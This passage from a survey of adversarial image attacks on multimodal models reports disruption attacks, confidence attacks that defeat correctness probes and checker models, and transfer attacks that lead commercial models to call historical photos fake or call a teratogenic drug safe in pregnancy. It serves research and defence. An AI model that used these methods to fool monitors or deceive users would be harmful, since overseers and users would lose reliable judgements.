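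### Disrupting an answer without choosing a new one

Success rates can look high because they count any change in the answer. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) combined two published attacks and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. Each pair contained a model's answers to the original image and the altered one. The text differed in 66% of the pairs, but only 50 of the answers to altered images (0.76%) contained any trace of the attacker's target, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, never changed its answer, so the other three models changed theirs in nearly every pair.

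The low figure is compatible with VMA's 90% because Liu and Lao's method passes a general-purpose attack image through a second network, which loses much of the detail, instead of optimising each photograph for its target. Still, disruption was about 90 times as common as planting a message. The few successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a model is already likely to copy out text, and an invoice is that kind of image.

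Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, made disruption the goal. Their work first appeared as a preprint in November 2025. They propose that website owners could embed such images to stop AI agents from operating their pages. The attack has no target text. It uses PGD to maximise the entropy of the next token's probabilities:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the 50 most likely tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and its maximum is about 3.9 (with natural logarithms), when all 50 are equally likely. The attack maximises the average entropy over four small open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6.

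Hoscilowicz and Janicki divided the entropy for the attacked screenshot by the higher of the entropies for the clean screenshot and one with random noise. Many attack studies lack this control. With no limit on the change to each pixel (ε = 1.0), the best setting raised entropy by a factor of 5.08 on average across the four models. With a barely visible change of at most 0.01 per pixel (ε = 0.01), or about 2.5 steps on the scale of 255, the best average was a factor of 2.30.

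The entropy for clean images was below 0.6, which corresponds to an even choice between fewer than two tokens. A 5.08-fold rise from 0.6 would give about 3.0, equivalent to an even choice between 21 tokens. The attack clearly raises entropy as intended, but the models' answers then went wrong in five different ways.

| Failure mode | What the model does | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Reports that it cannot see or process the image | Open models, especially when the attack covered only a patch of the page |
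| Subtle | Recognises the general kind of image but gets the content wrong or leaves it out | Open models, with patches and at smaller rises in entropy |
| Language switch | Moves into a non-English script unprompted | Open and commercial models |
| Delusional | Confidently describes objects that are not there | Open models at smaller rises in entropy, and commercial models |
| Collapse | Loses coherence and repeats itself | Open models at the highest entropy |

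Only the delusional mode is clearly a confident falsehood, though subtle errors can be too. Blindness is a form of abstention, and a program could easily detect a collapse. In the proposed use on websites, an agent that reports that it can't see the page will stop, but one that sees an imaginary page may act on it.

### How uncertainty about a token can produce an assured description

An attack that maximises uncertainty can still yield confident descriptions of things that do not exist, because it raises entropy at only one point, the end of the prompt, where the model is about to choose the first token of its answer. High entropy there need not mean that the model is uncertain about any fact.

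Suppose that the model gives "The", "This", "Your" and "Our" a probability of 0.25 each as the first word of its report on the invoice. The entropy is 1.39, more than twice the ceiling for the clean images. Yet all four words can lead to "invoice is already paid", so the high entropy reflects uncertainty about how to begin the sentence rather than about the false claim. If the model picks "The" and gives each of the next four words, including "paid", a probability of 0.98, the average probability over the five words is 0.83.

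The reader doesn't see how widely the initial probabilities were spread across possible tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and discards the alternatives, and nothing in this procedure adds a "perhaps" when the spread is wide. The next tokens depend on the ones already there. An answer that begins "A dramatic moment from" has to continue with some event, and the model has been trained extensively to write fluent captions.

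Other experiments support the idea that language models reconcile conflicting visual signals. In one of Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's altered images, the attacker replaces a dog with a cat, and Qwen3-VL describes a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original photograph. The researchers use the term "semantic fusion" for this combining of incompatible evidence into one coherent scene instead of reporting a conflict.

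They also found that when another attack weakened the original content without replacing it, the model's answers became uncertain. A model may therefore need some false content to build on before it invents something confidently, and a computed noise pattern might supply that content by accident. The confusion attack's results are consistent with this, since the delusional answers came with smaller rises in entropy and the largest rises led to collapse. This explanation is partly conjecture, because Hoscilowicz and Janicki did not track entropy through the rest of each answer. If it is right, entropy should fall sharply after the first few tokens of an invented description.

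A monitoring program that checks uncertainty at the first token could detect this attack, but one that averages uncertainty over a long answer, or checks it only at the word "paid", could miss it.

### The commercial models and the visible noise

Hoscilowicz and Janicki also gave their images to seven commercial models through a public comparison site, with the prompt "Describe this image." In the most successful setting, four of the seven described a scene that wasn't in the image: GPT-5.1, o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro. GPT-5.1 described a dramatic moment from a soccer match, and o3 described an educational display titled "Cell factory". Grok 4 refused, calling the picture a jailbreak image. Gemini 3.0 reasonably described it as what appeared to be corrupted static or noise.

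All of these images had ε = 1.0, so the noise was plainly visible. A person who checked the picture would know at once that something was wrong, but an unattended agent would have no one checking. At ε = 0.01, the images fooled no commercial model, and the models described the original website accurately.

The evidence is also thin. The results table gives one mark for each model and setting, with no success rate over repeated trials. The preprint adds a few screenshots, in which GPT-5 describes a map of central Europe and GPT-4o describes a vending machine. The preprint and the published version name different home pages as the base image but report identical entropy figures for full-image attacks, so it is unclear which page produced them.

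No one measured the commercial models' confidence. An attack counted as a success if the description was clearly unrelated to the actual image, and confidence was inferred from the tone. Without token probabilities, we can't tell whether the attack raised these models' entropy. The results for open models give some reason to doubt that it did. The setting that most raised entropy in open models not used in the attack, by a factor of 1.65, fooled none of the seven commercial models. The setting that fooled four of them had raised entropy by a factor of only 1.38.

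The commercial models may also have had little uncertainty to begin with. Asadi and colleagues found that models of the same generation often described images that nobody had attached, and an image of pure noise is similar to a missing one. The paper does not report how the commercial models responded to ordinary random noise. The setting that fooled none of them partly fills this gap, because its image could also change without limit, yet the models invented nothing. This suggests that the particular pattern mattered, but a few dozen single trials are too few to show how much.

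## Experiments with full access: changing confidence alone

Researchers attack confidence alone by optimising the image to change the model's confidence score while keeping its answer the same. They began with image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list and give every label a probability.

### Classifiers that keep their labels

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed how each pixel affected the probability of the classifier's chosen label, then changed the image to lower that probability if the label was right or raise it if the label was wrong. If the label changed, they halved the change to the image and tried again. The changes to the image can be tiny because they don't have to change the label.

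One classifier, EfficientNet, was right on 77.67% of the images both before and after the attack. But at an attack budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, almost all of the most confident fifth of its predictions were wrong. Since about 22% of all its predictions were wrong, that fifth contained nearly all its errors. Averaged over every possible confidence cutoff, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 7% to 55%.

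Galil and El-Yaniv also report damage at a tenth of that budget. That is about an eighth of one step in 8-bit pixel values, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the change.

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the loans its model is surest about. Watching for falling accuracy would not reveal the attack. The attacker needs to know which predictions are right, though they point out that some attackers won't care whether the predictions are right. Someone who wants bad loans approved can raise the confidence of every approval, and someone who wants invoices reported as paid could do the same for every "paid" prediction.

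Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured calibration instead of ranking. They tried lowering confidence everywhere, raising it everywhere, setting it at random, and lowering it on right answers while raising it on wrong ones. The last of these does the most harm in theory. At best, the attacker gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer 1/K, the lowest value a winning label can have among K labels. For a classifier with accuracy q:

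calibration error = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

With 100 labels and an accuracy of 88.1%, the highest possible calibration error without changing accuracy is 0.991. The attack raised the calibration error of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing its accuracy. It needed about 73 queries per image on average and no gradients.

Most of that damage came from lost confidence in right answers, which does not produce confident falsehoods. Average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50. When Obadinma and colleagues raised confidence on all answers, it reached 0.996, but the calibration error rose only to 0.124 because most of the answers were right. Raising confidence also took more queries than lowering it. Starting from about 90%, a ten-point rise took 36.5 queries on average, compared with 8.5 for a ten-point drop.

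Existing attack detectors were less effective on these images. One detector separated ordinary attacks from clean images perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC was only 0.72 against the combined attack.

Stated confidence is harder to change without also changing the answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the stated confidence of text-only language models. Their attacks significantly impaired it, but often changed the answers too.

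### Holding a whole answer fixed

Khanmohammadi and colleagues extended this line of work to multimodal models in August 2026. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a single label, a multimodal model writes a string of tokens, any of which might change. The researchers used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and the confidence score as the objective, while requiring every token of the original answer to stay ahead of its highest-scoring alternative by a set margin. They then saved the image as an 8-bit file, ran the model again and checked that the answer was identical byte for byte. Of 12,000 answers, 11,959 passed, and they dropped the rest.

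The experiments used the open models InternVL3.5 (2 billion parameters), Molmo2 (4 billion), LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The questions came from GQA and VQAv2, two collections of questions about photographs, and from POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. The sample for each model and benchmark had 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

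The seven confidence scores cover most of the usual designs:

- the probability of the answer's tokens
- a probe at the end of the question and another at the end of the answer
- two versions of a score that measures how stable the answer is when researchers disturb the network's internal activity
- a combination of the individual scores
- a probe confined to the internal directions that determine the choice of answer (the "answer-coupled" probe)

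Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven confidence scores was between 0.72 and 0.83 across the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower in every pairing, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROCs were below 0.5. For InternVL on POPE, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.779 to 0.000, so practically every wrong answer now scored higher than every right one.

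An attacker who does not know which answers are right can still push the model's high confidence scores down and its low ones up. This works because the original scores tend to be higher for right answers. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 would give an AUROC of 0.2. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this weaker attacker on the two probes for which they had separate data to set the dividing line between high and low scores. Across the twelve pairings, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, all below 0.5. The table shows the results on GQA.

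| Model | No attack | Attacker knows the right answers | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| Molmo2 | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |

*The first two columns of figures are medians over seven scores, the last over two.*

Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat an attacker who knows the right answers as a worst case, since a real attacker wouldn't know them. That seems right for someone tampering with images in bulk. But a person who doctors one invoice probably knows whether it has been paid, and with full access can run the model to see what it answers, so the worst case may be the more realistic one for a single chosen image.

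Holding the answer fixed only fixes which token is most probable at each step. The attack can still change the probabilities of all the other tokens, and the confidence scores may only reflect those changes. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, at every token of the answer.

With KL divergence limited to 0.2 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), the attack on the end-of-answer probe kept 62% of its effect on average. For InternVL on GQA, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.793 without the limit (from 0.810 to 0.017) and by 0.380 with it (to 0.430), so the attack kept 48% of its effect. The AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all twelve pairings. At 0.05 nats, the attack kept 36% of its effect, and the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in only four pairings.

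The objection is partly right, but it is hard to explain Gemma's results that way. Changing pixels by a single step already moves Gemma's output distribution by about 0.11 nats, so a limit of 0.2 nats leaves the attacker little room to shift it further. Answers sampled under attack differed from the model's normal answers no more than the normal answers differed from one another. Even so, 83% to 93% of the effect remained under this limit.

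### Right and wrong answers with the same wording

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. In some pairs the two answers have the same wording, such as a "paid" that is right on one invoice and a "paid" that is wrong on another. Suppose these make up a share w of all the pairs. Computing the AUROC for each kind of pair separately and weighting it by that kind's share gives

AUROC = w × AUROC(same answer) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different answers)

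This is only a regrouping, so it holds exactly for any set of scores. It is useful because the wording cannot help rank two identical answers. If a model is usually right when it says "no" and often wrong when it says "yes", a score can do fairly well by favouring "no", but it needs other evidence to rank one "yes" above another.

The formula accounts for the one profile that did not fall below 0.5, the answer-coupled probe for Molmo on POPE. Every answer there is yes or no, and 52.5% of the pairs had matching answers:

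0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 ≈ 0.520

InternVL had almost as many matching pairs on POPE, 49.8%, but its AUROC on them fell to 0.002. The results differ because the attacker could move InternVL's scores further without changing its answers. The ranges of possible scores overlapped in 99.8% of InternVL's matching pairs, so the attacker could reverse the order of nearly all of them. For Molmo, the ranges overlapped in only 36% of the matching pairs, and the attacker could not reverse the rest.

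An AUROC of 0.520 isn't much of a success. Its 95% interval, 0.483 to 0.557, includes chance, and the probe scored only 0.671 before the attack. The other six scores for Molmo on POPE all fell to 0.000. An agent that may answer only "paid" or "unpaid" would face the same difficulty as these models on POPE, since many of its right and wrong answers would be worded identically.

### What gets through the gate

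A low AUROC does not show that wrong answers look trustworthy, because an attacker could produce one just by lowering the confidence scores of right answers. A gate would then withhold more right answers but let through no more wrong ones. Measuring confident falsehoods requires counting the wrong answers that score above a fixed threshold.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate on the combined score and set its threshold so that it wrongly accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Of 500 wrong answers, it accepted 50 and rejected 450. They then used images optimised against token probability, not against the gate's own score. In the worst pairing, InternVL on POPE, 84.8% of the rejected wrong answers now got through, or about 382 of the 450. (One table in the paper could be read as giving a share of all 500, which would make it 424.)

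Based on the figure of 382, the number of answers the gate accepted rose from about 195 to about 530, while the number of those that were right fell from 145 to fewer than 100. That test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but InternVL is right far more often in normal use, so the researchers also reweighted the results to match its usual accuracy on POPE.

| InternVL on POPE | Accuracy of accepted answers, half of all answers wrong | At the model's usual accuracy |
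|---|---|---|
| No gate | 50% | 89.5% |
| Gate, clean images | 74.4% | 96.1% |
| Gate, attack on token probability | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Gate, attack on the gate's own score | 8.1% | 42.8% |

Under attack, the office would do better to accept every answer than to use the gate. This was also true in 8 of the 12 pairings when the attack targeted token probability, and in all 12 when it targeted the gate.

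The worst pairing is far from typical. Across the twelve pairings, the median share of wrong answers that got through the gate was about 40% for the attack on token probability and 54% for the attack on the gate. For Gemma, the attack on token probability got less than 10% of wrong answers through on each benchmark. The comparison with having no gate also assumes that the attacker has altered every image the office receives. If only one invoice in a thousand is altered, the gate still helps with the other 999. The relevant measure is then the chance that the altered invoice passes.

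A person who reads only the agent's report would see no difference. The attack works on software that reads the score.

### Attempts to build a sturdier score

The researchers next tried to train probes that would resist the attack. They penalised each probe for changing its output on attacked images and varied the strength of the penalty. They had decided in advance that a successful probe must have an AUROC above 0.55 under attack and a clean AUROC higher than that achievable from the wording of the answer alone. No probe met both criteria in any of the twelve pairings.

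For Gemma on POPE, a heavier penalty made the probe more resistant to the attack but worse on clean images. With a light penalty, its AUROC was 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. With the heaviest, it was 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack. The probe that came closest to doing well on both was for LLaVA on POPE, with 0.755 on clean images and 0.536 under attack. A control score that ignored the pixels was unaffected by the attack but too weak to be useful.

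These probes all read the internal state of a model whose weights stayed fixed. A probe cannot change that state, so it can only learn to ignore the parts that the attack alters, and those evidently include the parts that carry information about correctness. Retraining the vision encoder or the whole model might make the internal state harder to alter, but the study did not try this.

### Asking a second model

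An office could instead give the image, the question and the answer to another model and ask whether the answer is correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested twelve pairs of answering model and checker. The attacker always had full access to the answering model, while its access to the checker varied across four levels. The researchers could not compute exact gradients for the three pairs with Molmo as the checker, so the table also gives averages that exclude those pairs.

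| Attacker's access to the checker | Checker's AUROC, all 12 pairs | The 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Its numerical scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Its gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

With no access to the checker, the attacker could only use images optimised against the answering model. On those images the checker had an AUROC of 0.571, compared with about 0.05 for the answering model's own confidence score. That is an advantage, although the checker was only modestly better than chance before the attack, at 0.655. Seeing the checker's numerical scores made the attack more effective, but seeing only its yes-or-no decisions did not. With access to its gradients, the attacker could make the checker about as unreliable as the answering model's internal scores.

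The judgements hardest to overturn were the ones the checker had been surest of on the original image. In the strongest pair, these judgements started about seven times as far from the decision boundary as the ones the attacker flipped. A more capable checker should therefore be harder to attack, at least for someone who can only send it queries. Keeping its numerical scores private also looks worthwhile.

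### Compression and added noise

Compressing an image can remove part of a perturbation. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried five treatments that take little compute, and JPEG compression at quality 50 worked best. On the end-of-question probe, the attacker could still move the score over 38% to 76% of the original range. Compression also changed between 3% and 36% of the model's own answers, a serious drawback for an office that wants to read invoices correctly. The attacker in this test did not account for compression, so these figures probably make it look more effective than it would be against one who did.

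Randomised smoothing adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the scores. For LLaVA on GQA, the smoothed end-of-answer probe had an AUROC of 0.808 on clean images and 0.784 on attacked ones, but the AUROC fell to 0.200 when the researchers computed the attack with the noise included. For InternVL on GQA, the corresponding attack lowered it from 0.779 to 0.175. These two cases show that a defence can appear to work only because it has not been tested against an attack designed to defeat it. The researchers did not run this version of the attack against Molmo or Gemma.

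### Longer answers and other models

Most answers in these experiments were a few tokens long, and results with longer answers were mixed. To get longer answers, the researchers prompted three of the models to reason before answering and used Molmo's replies, which are naturally longer. The typical answer then ran to dozens of tokens, and no two were alike. Keeping such a long answer unchanged is difficult, and only about 3% of the attack's steps did so.

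| Model | End-of-question probe, clean → attacked | End-of-answer probe, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 |
| Molmo2 | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 |

The probes for InternVL and LLaVA remained reasonably reliable under attack, for unknown reasons. Model size, answer length and sensitivity to small pixel changes do not explain the difference between these two models and the others. Token probability fell far below 0.5 for all four models, but it started between only 0.515 and 0.627, so it was a poor guide on long answers even without an attack.

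The main results do not cover stated confidence or methods that ask the model the same question many times and compare the answers. The experiments included no models larger than 12 billion parameters. A person looking closely could notice the perturbations in a minority of images.

The attacker also needs full access to the model and must compute a new perturbation for every image. A single pattern applied to all images had little more effect than random noise of the same size. Images computed on one model lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on that model, but by at most 0.05 on any other.

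Work on classifiers gives some reason for caution about that last result. Galil and El-Yaniv computed perturbations on ten classifiers at once, using only the target's labels, and still raised EfficientNet's average error among accepted predictions from 7% to 30%. They allowed larger perturbations in that test, up to about 13/255 compared with 8/255 here, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed each transferred image on a single model. Attacks computed on several multimodal models at once might transfer better.

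## Experiments on commercial models whose workings are hidden

An attacker targeting a commercial model usually has to rely on transfer, meaning that perturbations developed on other models also work on the target. Perturbations that changed only a confidence score hardly transferred, and the Adversarial Confusion Attack needed plainly visible noise. Perturbations that change what an image appears to depict transfer far better.

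### Matching embeddings

Zhang and colleagues study what they call AI authority laundering, in which an attacker's falsehood reaches people as an AI system's own judgement. Their method dates from 2016. It needs a source image, which a person will see, and a target, which the model should respond to as if it were the image. The target can be another picture or a phrase such as "fake news", because CLIP encoders give a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. PGD then searches within the perturbation budget for the version of the source image whose embeddings come closest to the target's on several public encoders at once:

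maximise Σ cos(f(x), f(target)), with ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the encoders f. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose one pattern scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 on three encoders, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The search picks the second because its total is higher, 1.8 against 1.3. A pattern that works on three different encoders is more likely to work on a fourth that the attacker cannot inspect.

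This objective does not include a question, an answer or a confidence score. The commercial model writes its own reply to whatever the user asks, so the reply fits the question. VMA instead forces a model to output a fixed sentence, which may not fit the question.

Some evidence suggests why these patterns carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues altered random noise to match the text "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words, so the perturbation had apparently drawn the target faintly into the image instead of exploiting a quirk of one network. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how different networks arrange the same 1,000 captioned photographs. A public CLIP encoder and the open model InternVL 3.5 arranged them similarly in their later layers, and some earlier pairs of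 layers were more alike than the final pair. An attack that matched several late layers succeeded on 77.1% of images across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for an older attack that used the same three encoders but only their last layers. The new attack also used text descriptions and other refinements, so the extra layers account for only part of the gain.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against commercial models than against open ones, so it uses several encoders and varied versions of the input in its commercial tests.

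### What complete control of the image could achieve

Before computing any perturbation, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker, the "perception oracle", who can show the user one image (the source) and the model another (the target). The model is otherwise unchanged and answers honestly about the image it receives. If the oracle cannot obtain a particular falsehood, no real attack of this kind can, because a perturbation can at best make the model process the source image exactly as it would process the target.

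The oracle can easily make a model misidentify someone by substituting a picture of another person. But it can't make a model with access to current news answer "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today, because no picture makes that an honest answer and the model would find nothing to corroborate it.

An attacker who also controls the question can get around this. The user sees a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, while the model receives a photograph of Musk and the question "who is it?" The model correctly names him. A user who sees the headline above the answer will conclude that Musk is dead, although the model has not said that anyone died.

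For the office agent, the oracle would replace the unpaid invoice with a picture of a paid one. An agent that relies on the picture would report "paid", but one that also checks the bank ledger, which changes to the picture can't alter, would find no payment. The target also limits how confident the falsehood can be, because if the model would hedge when reading a genuine copy of the target, an honest answer to a perfect imitation should contain the same hedge.

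### Historical photographs called fake

Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs to match the phrase "fake news", within a perturbation limit of 8/255. The photographs showed well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They asked six models whether the events were real, five times for each photograph, and had GPT-4o-mini classify the answers.

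| Model | Answers calling the event fake, out of 40 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 | 97.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37.5% |

According to the paper's text, the attack fooled every model except Claude in most cases, but the figure for Qwen is just under half. Each percentage is based on only eight photographs, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

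The paper gives no rate for the unaltered photographs. These are famous pictures of famous events, and GPT 5.4 would be unlikely to call two thirds of them fake, so the alteration probably had a large effect. It is less clear why. ChatGPT replied that the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", which was true of the altered file. A model might have given the same verdict by detecting the noise, even if the noise had nothing to do with the phrase "fake news". The paper lacks a control in which the same photographs are altered by the same amount to match a neutral phrase such as "a landscape", so some of these answers may be a correct detection of tampering followed by a wrong conclusion about history.

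### Medicines, food and faces

The medical example does not have this ambiguity. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of its packaging to match Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked models whether the product shown was safe to take during pregnancy. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick each said yes in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and warned against it.

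The budget here was 32/255, which let each pixel value change by about an eighth of its full range. This was four times the usual budget, because the name on the box made the image harder to disguise. In the version shown for ChatGPT, the user also asked for the conclusion without an explanation, which leaves little room for caveats.

The reverse also worked on Grok. When the researchers altered an image of a Tylenol packet to match Roaccutane, Grok warned of severe birth defects, although the medical consensus treats Tylenol, a common painkiller, as safe in pregnancy. Grok also approved of eating a death cap mushroom whose image had been altered to match an oyster mushroom, and supplied a recipe for a pufferfish whose image had been altered to match a rockfish. These are single demonstrations on one model, so they provide little evidence of how often such an attack would work.

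The identity experiment is more systematic. Zhang and colleagues took portraits of ten public figures and altered each one to match each of the other nine (the targets), giving 90 images. Claude and GPT refuse to identify people in pictures, so the experiment used the four remaining models. The paper reports how often each model named the target and how often it failed to name the real person. Converting these rates to counts shows how many times each model named the target, the real person, or neither.

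| Model | Named the target | Named neither person | Named the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 49 (54.4%) | 37 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44 (48.9%) | 35 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32 (35.6%) | 54 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 (22.2%) | 56 | 14 |

Stopping a model from identifying someone correctly is much easier than making it name a chosen person instead. The middle column, which holds more than half of all the images for Gemini, matters most for judging confidence, but the paper does not break it down. It could contain the names of third people, which would be confident falsehoods, or replies such as "I don't recognise this person", which would be abstentions.

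With a budget of 4/255, all four models almost never named the target, and they did so substantially more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. Attacks between two people of the same gender worked better than attacks across genders, though ten people are too few to establish such patterns.

One result casts doubt on the idea that text protects an image. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a *New York Times* article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to match a picture of Elon Musk. The article named Ahn, but every model except Llama identified its subject as Musk in every attempt. Two of these models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had declined to identify anyone in a similar screenshot about an arrest for drug dealing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the criminal subject matter caused those refusals. If so, the alteration did not overcome a refusal in the Ahn test, because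 the question about the actor did not trigger one.

### Where these attacks fail

Despite that example, prominent text is the main obstacle to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in each news screenshot, the attack failed on every model. It worked only when the perturbation also covered the text. Even then, when asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the article and gave the right name.

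An invoice is almost entirely text, so it should be among the harder images to attack in this way. The attack also has to make the model misread a particular word, while the embedding of a whole page mostly reflects what kind of document it is. An unpaid invoice and a paid one may already have similar embeddings, which leaves the attacker with little difference to exploit. None of these experiments tested documents where the answer depends on one word.

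Long answers can reveal the attack. When Grok was asked an open question about the altered Tylenol packet, it gave its false warning and then discussed Roaccutane by name, which a user holding a box of Tylenol would notice. When the question also asked for a single sentence, Grok still gave the false warning but left out the explanation that exposed it. Software that accepts only "paid" or "unpaid" as an answer also excludes such explanations, so the attacker doesn't need to ask for a short answer.

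The perturbations can be visible even at 4/255 or 8/255, particularly in high-resolution images. Zhang and colleagues say that many of their images contain faint features of the target, which may partly explain why they transfer.

They describe their success rates as a lower bound, since a real attacker could test many versions on a private account and publish only the one that worked. They also used a basic method. However, they chose suitable source and target images by hand, so the rates do not show how often the attack would work with an arbitrary picture and an arbitrary falsehood. Studies that pair images at random give better evidence of that.

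### Random pairs and newer models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 source photographs with a randomly drawn target photograph. The attack alters the source within a perturbation budget of 16/255. The commercial model then describes the altered image and the target in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

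The attack aligns the embedding of the whole image and also matches clusters of patches between the two images. It varies brightness and colour balance during the search so that the pattern depends less on one encoder's processing. In August 2026, the researchers tested it on models released after their main experiments. The table compares it with MPCAttack, an attack published earlier in 2026.

| Model | MPCAttack | New attack |
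|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

GPT and Claude became somewhat harder to fool from one version to the next, while Gemini became slightly easier. Success rates often vary more between attacks than between successive models. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only against the older attack would have measured about half the success rate of the newer one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports that a newer model was easier to fool, with success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

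Chance matches do not explain these rates. Jia and colleagues also ran two older attacks, AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, with the same budget and scoring, and neither succeeded on more than 1% of images with any of the six commercial models in the main comparison. Descriptions of two unrelated photographs therefore seem to pass the test only rarely.

However, a success in this test can be a loose match. Jia and colleagues take a score of 0.5 to mean that the altered image shares the target's subject, and the average score over all images on Claude Opus 5 was only 0.59. A description can share the target's main subject and still get most details wrong. That would be enough to misdescribe a street scene, but perhaps not to produce a specific false claim.

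Attackers seem to gain little from using the commercial model's responses to guide their perturbations. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report success rates of up to 93% for perturbations guided only by an open model's responses, compared with up to 97% for those guided by the commercial model's.

The budget affects these attacks as strongly as it affected the identity experiment. Nie and colleagues' method had an average success rate across six commercial models of 47.7% at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. On Claude 4.6 alone, the rate rose from 40% to 82%.

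Nie and colleagues also tested whether their altered images still work when the question changes, which was VMA's weakness. They asked the six models questions about the original photographs, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on altered ones. This is consistent with an attack that changes what the model extracts from the image, since the model would then answer every question from the same substituted content. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the new errors were assertions, because a reply that the object is not visible also counts as wrong.

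Longer reasoning did not reliably protect against the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. In one example, the model described the image correctly when it answered immediately, but described the attacker's scene after reasoning. If the error is in the embeddings, the model is reasoning from an incorrect representation of the image.

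These attacks are beginning to need less computation. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a perturbation directly from a source and a target. An existing attack that started from the network's output reached 63.4% success on six open models after 50 optimisation steps, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from a random start. The network's output also raised the success rate of the strongest earlier configuration by 4.4 percentage points on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are among the newest models in any of these studies. Shahgir and colleagues present the work partly as a way to protect pictures from automated scraping.

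*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes a single perturbation that pushes any image it is added to towards a chosen target. On images not used to compute the perturbation, this approach beat the best earlier method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, both now old models.

### Models used as judges

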